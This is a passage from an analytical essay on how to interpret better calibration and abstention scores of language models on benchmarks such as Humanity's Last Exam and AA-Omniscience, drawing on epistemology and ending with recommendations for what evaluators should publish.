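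In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against defining credence by betting. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences, and so no inclination to bet, but who still finds some things more likely than others. If such a monk is possible, a model that is indifferent to money could still have credences, though we couldn't measure them by offering it bets for money.

People are much like models on questions such as how many airports Bolivia has. Someone who makes up a figure might well make up a different one if the question were worded differently. Nobody concludes that such people have no beliefs, so wording effects alone can't show that a model has none. But the comparison doesn't show that people or models have one exact credence about the number of airports. For questions like this, the single probability p that scoring theory assumes is an idealisation for people too.

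The comparison is less close for the woman on the train, whose 70% existed before anyone asked. A model starts each new chat with the same weights but no memory of earlier conversations, unless the software gives it notes. Any lasting opinion has to be in the weights, and the contradictions between chats are evidence that the weights often don't fix one figure per proposition. A person who has given two figures for the same thing can also notice the conflict and settle on one. Models mostly avoid the conflict when both questions come up in one chat, but the figure they settle on doesn't carry over to the next.

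## What a better score shows about epistemic progress

Researchers can score a model's replies against the correct answers whether or not the model has a credence behind each reply. So when a developer announces a better score, readers can ask what changed in the replies without knowing whether the model believes anything.

### Four ways to gain points

A model can score higher by answering more questions correctly. With the same number of correct answers, it can score higher by distinguishing them better from its wrong ones, or by giving more accurate probabilities without distinguishing them any better. It can also gain points by following the test's format more closely, for instance by writing its confidence in a form that the grading program can read.

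Models A, B and C from the earlier sections each got 60 of 100 questions right. A always stated a confidence of 0.6, and C always stated 0.95. B stated 0.9 on 60 questions and 0.15 on the other 40, and was calibrated at both levels. The table shows how each kind of change could affect a Brier score, where lower is better. In the last row, the program at first cannot read half of B's confidence figures in each group and counts them as 0.5.

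| Change | Example | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| More right answers | A gets 70 right and states 0.7 | 0.24 → 0.21 |
| Better separation | A becomes B | 0.24 → 0.105 |
| More accurate probabilities | C becomes A | 0.3625 → 0.24 |
| Closer to the format | The program can read all of B's figures | 0.1775 → 0.105 |

Turning C into A only requires replacing every 0.95 with 0.6. This correction is the same for every question, so it adds no information about any particular answer. Turning A into B requires new information about whether each question belongs with the 60 likely successes or the 40 likely failures.

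For calibrated models, the logarithmic score measures this information. B's score is better than A's by 0.309, which equals 0.45 bits per question, out of the 0.97 bits needed to mark every answer right or wrong. Turning C into A improves the score by more, 0.556, but adds no information about which answers are right, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to whether it adds such information.

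Format can matter even more on tests that allow abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, B scores 0.36 points per question if it declines the 40 doubtful questions and −0.60 if it answers everything. A line in the prompt that specifies how to abstain, like the one Moon tested, might account for the whole gap between these scores.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's many contributors, includes calibration errors for eight models on Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers prompted each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They calculated the root-mean-square error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

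| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |

The last column is the sum of the other two. It is an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence, because an average gap is never larger than the root mean square of the gaps. The true average is close to this limit if the model is about equally overconfident on all its answers.

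Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, calibration error fell by 16 points and accuracy rose by 17, so the sum of the two barely changed. A model that kept claiming about 93% confidence and got more questions right would produce the same figures, so the lower error doesn't necessarily show progress in judging uncertainty. By contrast, GPT-5's average confidence was at most about 75%, so it probably stated lower confidence than GPT-4o did, as well as getting more questions right.

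The lower calibration errors were still not good. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of this calibration error, so GPT-5's Brier score was at least about 0.25. Stating 25%, roughly its overall accuracy, for every answer would have scored 0.19, which is better. GPT-5's overall accuracy was therefore a better estimate of the probability that an answer was correct than its stated percentages.

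A model that was well calibrated on ordinary exam questions would also look overconfident on this exam, because its organisers tried each proposed question on several frontier models and kept those the models failed. This effect is strongest for models from the time of the filtering. The developers of Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had access to the questions, which were public before those models came out.

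The series therefore gives good evidence of more right answers, and some evidence that GPT-5 stated lower confidence overall. It gives no evidence about whether confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model could halve its error without any improvement in separation by saying "45%" instead of "90%" every time.

### Net scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The test scales the total to run from −100 to 100, so a model that always abstains scores 0.

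A one-point penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and Kalai and colleagues suggest stating both the penalty and the threshold in the prompt. If the prompt omits them, a model's score depends partly on whether the threshold it happens to use is near 50%, which is a matter of test format.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its many correct answers. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, although Artificial Analysis's standings at the time put its accuracy at 55%, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, so it was about 22% for the newer model and, if the launch score still held, about 43% for the older one.

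The newer model gave about 21 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer right answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld 22 answers per hundred questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right ones. The newer model therefore chose well which answers to withhold, unless it learned many new facts and withheld about as many old ones. The figures don't show whether it had new information to guide this choice or had begun to use information that Gemini 3 Pro already had. Gemini 3 Pro had some such information, because the consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' study removed about two of its wrong answers for each right one.

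Artificial Analysis launched a revised test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 that were already public. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on the new one, so plotting 13, 33 and the latest figure on a single line would be misleading.

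Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate. The company defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not fully right, including partial answers and abstentions. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on 22%.

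Carbon therefore leads even though it gave fewer right answers than Fable. Its lead depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable would be ahead if the penalty were less than about half a point, and at 3 points per error Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 2. Carbon may separate its right answers from its wrong ones better, or Fable may separate them equally well but use a looser cut-off for answering. One pair of totals for each model isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

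Artificial Analysis also compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The average difference was only 0.2 points, so at launch the models had no visible advantage on the public questions. The comparison will be more informative in a year, when developers have had time to train on the public questions.

### The trouble with a hallucination rate

The hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it did not get right, so the rate can rise when a model improves. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had gained 7 points on the index over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%. If Opus 4.8 got half the questions right, these changes imply that Opus 5 gave about nine more right answers per hundred questions and only about two more wrong ones. In that case, more than half of the rise in the rate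 comes from the smaller denominator.

A low hallucination rate is easy to reach for the opposite reason. In a June 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis standings, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. In April, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, but neither had the highest net score. A developer can usually find one measure on which its model leads.

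Artificial Analysis includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, but it uses accuracy (10% of the index) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%) instead of the net score. This combination can lower a model's index when it answers one more question correctly. A model with Fable 5.1's rounded figures of 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 other replies gets 8.36 index points from the test. If one of its abstentions became a right answer, accuracy would add 0.10 points, but the hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31 and subtract 0.11. The net score doesn't have this fault.

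### What system cards add

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe their own tests of it. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as matching or beating Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. On AA-Omniscience, it beat Fable by two points, and its accuracy in that setting was no higher than 66%. It must therefore have given at least four fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable, so the gain came from fewer errors and not from more knowledge.

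Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to documents. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If its other answers stayed the same, slightly under half of the additional answers were right. This is the expected result if only the model's confidence cut-off for answering had moved, because answers near the cut-off should be right about half the time under this scoring rule. Taken alone, the rise in right answers could be mistaken for a gain in knowledge.

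*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an earlier case that is easier to interpret. The model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. It was unsure on 12.9%, so it got about 27% wrong. A change in the confidence cut-off for answering could explain the 19-point rise only if Opus 4.6 had declined a great many questions it could answer. Most of the rise probably came from new knowledge, but confirming that would require a test that forces both models to answer every question.

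### Who earns the credit

Suppose a company sells model C with a small program that changes every "95%" to "60%". Customers now see the same figures that A gives, and they are better informed about how often the product is right. C itself hasn't changed, so the credit belongs to whoever graded a sample of its answers and found the right figure.

Several improvements described earlier are of this kind. For example, Tian and colleagues converted words such as "likely" into numbers and left the replies unchanged. The trained selector of Terven and colleagues is a less clear case. It added new information about individual questions, but that information came from a second network, so the improvement belongs to the two networks together.

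Damani and colleagues changed the answering model itself. The better ordering of right and wrong answers can be credited to the model because it carried over to other tests, but the general level of confidence cannot, because it suited only the training questions.

These cases suggest that the model deserves credit for whatever improvement remains when an evaluator changes the wording and the subject. If an improvement appears only under one prompt and one group of settings, the credit belongs to the model and its protocol together. If it requires graded answers from the same test, the credit belongs largely to the evaluator.

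Leaderboards rank models together with their test protocols, though readers may forget this. The second-place entry on AA-Omniscience is Claude Opus 5.5 at its "Max" setting with a default fallback, with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grading its replies. Ranking this combination is right for a buyer who will use the same settings, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a new generation of models is better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

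### A calibrated thermometer and a knower

Model C always reports 95% confidence, and Model A always reports 60%, which matches its average accuracy. Turning C into A changes the reported number, but that number still doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Model B reports only two levels of confidence, but its confidence varies with how likely its answers are to be correct.

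In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong compared some simple kinds of knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. In suitable conditions, the thermometer would not show a given temperature unless that were the actual temperature, and a person can know that the room is hot if her belief is connected to the heat in a similar way. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A thermometer is reliable but has no beliefs, so reliabilists don't have to say that it knows the temperature.

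Jeffrey Dunn and Weng Hong Tang have extended reliabilism to credences, with calibration playing the role of reliability. A simple version of this view ranks A and B equally, which was also a problem for calibration as a goal of credence. It is also unclear which process to assess, since a model may be reliable on trivia and unreliable on medicine. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem. A benchmark's set of questions settles which process counts, but another benchmark may use a different set.

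In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that makes him believe the correct temperature. He doesn't know about the device and has never checked these beliefs. Lehrer thinks that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no reason to trust them. A strict reliabilist can answer that he does know it but doesn't know that he knows. On the reliabilist view, accuracy is enough for knowledge in a model whose percentages became accurate through training, if the model has beliefs at all, but on Lehrer's view it would also need some grasp of why its percentages deserve trust.

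Under credit theories, it matters whether a true belief is due to the believer's own ability. Ernest Sosa gives the example of an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A gust blows the archer's skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back, so the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. John Greco adds that an ability counts as a person's own only if it is properly integrated with the rest of her thinking. Truetemp's device is not integrated in this way. For a language model, the natural evidence of integration would be confidence that guides its choices, responds to evidence and fits its confidence in related claims. The best models do well on the first two and less well on the third.

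Duncan Pritchard describes a man called Temp who forms his beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the temperature always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but only because the helper changes the room to fit them. A benchmark can accidentally produce a similar match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Damani and colleagues' binary-trained model looked fairly well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because the questions were easy enough to raise its accuracy to the level of its stated confidence.

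Credit theories can be too demanding. In Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by for directions to a tower. She comes to know where it is, although most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Language models get nearly everything from other people's writing, so dependence on others can't by itself disqualify them. But it also can't make the stuck needle's reading count as knowledge. The visitor would have formed a different belief if the passer-by had known the tower to be elsewhere, while A would have stated 0.6 for any answer.

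A better score is evidence that a model is a better instrument, but showing that it is a better knower takes further evidence. For many purposes, the instrument matters most. Better thermometers advanced physics, for example, but only because physicists could read them.

### What readers infer

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a model's confidence. They showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence and with the correct answers.

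People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues call the first problem the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, so that the explanations expressed doubt when that confidence was low.

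If a user ignores model B's confidence figures and takes every fluent answer to be 90% likely to be correct, her own credences have a Brier score of 0.33. She would have done better by assigning 0.6 to every answer. By ignoring the figures, she loses all the information that distinguishes B from A.

The experiments measured judgements about quiz answers rather than decisions with something at stake, and the models are now old. People who work with one system every day may learn to discount its confident tone. But the study shows that an improvement in a model's internal confidence does not by itself benefit its users, and that the model's wording can convey some of that improvement to them.

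### Safety through silence

A critic may object that rewarding abstention makes models look safe by making them say less, and some of the record supports this. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the latest AA-Omniscience, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. These results imply that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, at least ten percentage points below Carbon, while giving at most two or three fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. On these figures, only a reader who would deduct at least four points for a wrong answer, and so want a model to answer only when it is at least 80% confident, should prefer Argon.

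The net score is less open to the objection, since a model loses a point for each right answer it withholds. It still tacitly assumes that hearing "I don't know" leaves a person exactly where she was. No benchmark of isolated questions can measure the actual effect, which depends on what she does next. The abstention may have helped her if she then asks a doctor, but it may have harmed her if she turns to a rumour or a worse chatbot, or gives up on a question that the model would probably have answered correctly.

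Abstaining also wastes information. At a threshold of 0.75, model A declines all 100 questions, withholding 60 right answers along with 40 wrong ones. A user who can check answers easily would rather see all 100 with "60%" beside them. Partial answers raise the same issue, because Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a reply that narrows a question to two candidates. Stating an answer with its probability preserves more of the model's information, provided that people read the probability correctly, which Steyvers and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt.

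The objection holds when a developer publishes only a hallucination rate. It is weak when the developer also publishes coverage and the score for always abstaining, because anyone can then see how many right answers the model lost by abstaining.

### What to publish with a score

The most useful figures are simple counts of right, wrong, partial and missing answers from the old and new models on the same questions. Readers can then apply whatever penalty they choose. The counts should cover several stated thresholds, because one threshold can't show whether a model follows the rule. Making the model guess on each question it declined would show whether it declined the right ones, as a similar test did for GPT-5-mini.

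For stated probabilities, a developer should publish accuracy, AUROC and at least one proper score. It helps to compare the Brier score with that of a model which always states its own overall accuracy. The Brier skill score is

1 − Brier score / (ō(1 − ō)),

where ō is the share of right answers. It is 0 for A, about 0.56 for B and −0.51 for C. A model that gets 95% right and always states 0.95 also has a skill score of 0, despite its low Brier score.

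An evaluator can recalibrate both models on one set of questions and compare them on another to see why the new model scores better. If its advantage disappears, the original gain came from confidence levels that better matched its accuracy. If the advantage remains and the two models have similar accuracy, the new model's confidence probably distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones better. Repeating the comparison with a different prompt and a new subject would show how much of the advantage depends on the test protocol, so the published report should include the whole prompt, the settings, the grader and any announced penalty. Showing that users are better informed would require a test with users.

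Some of this would take little extra work. Artificial Analysis now runs models on HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The official prompt instructs models to give a confidence score with every answer, but the company reports only the share of correct answers. It could calculate an AUROC and a skill score for each model from the replies it already collects.
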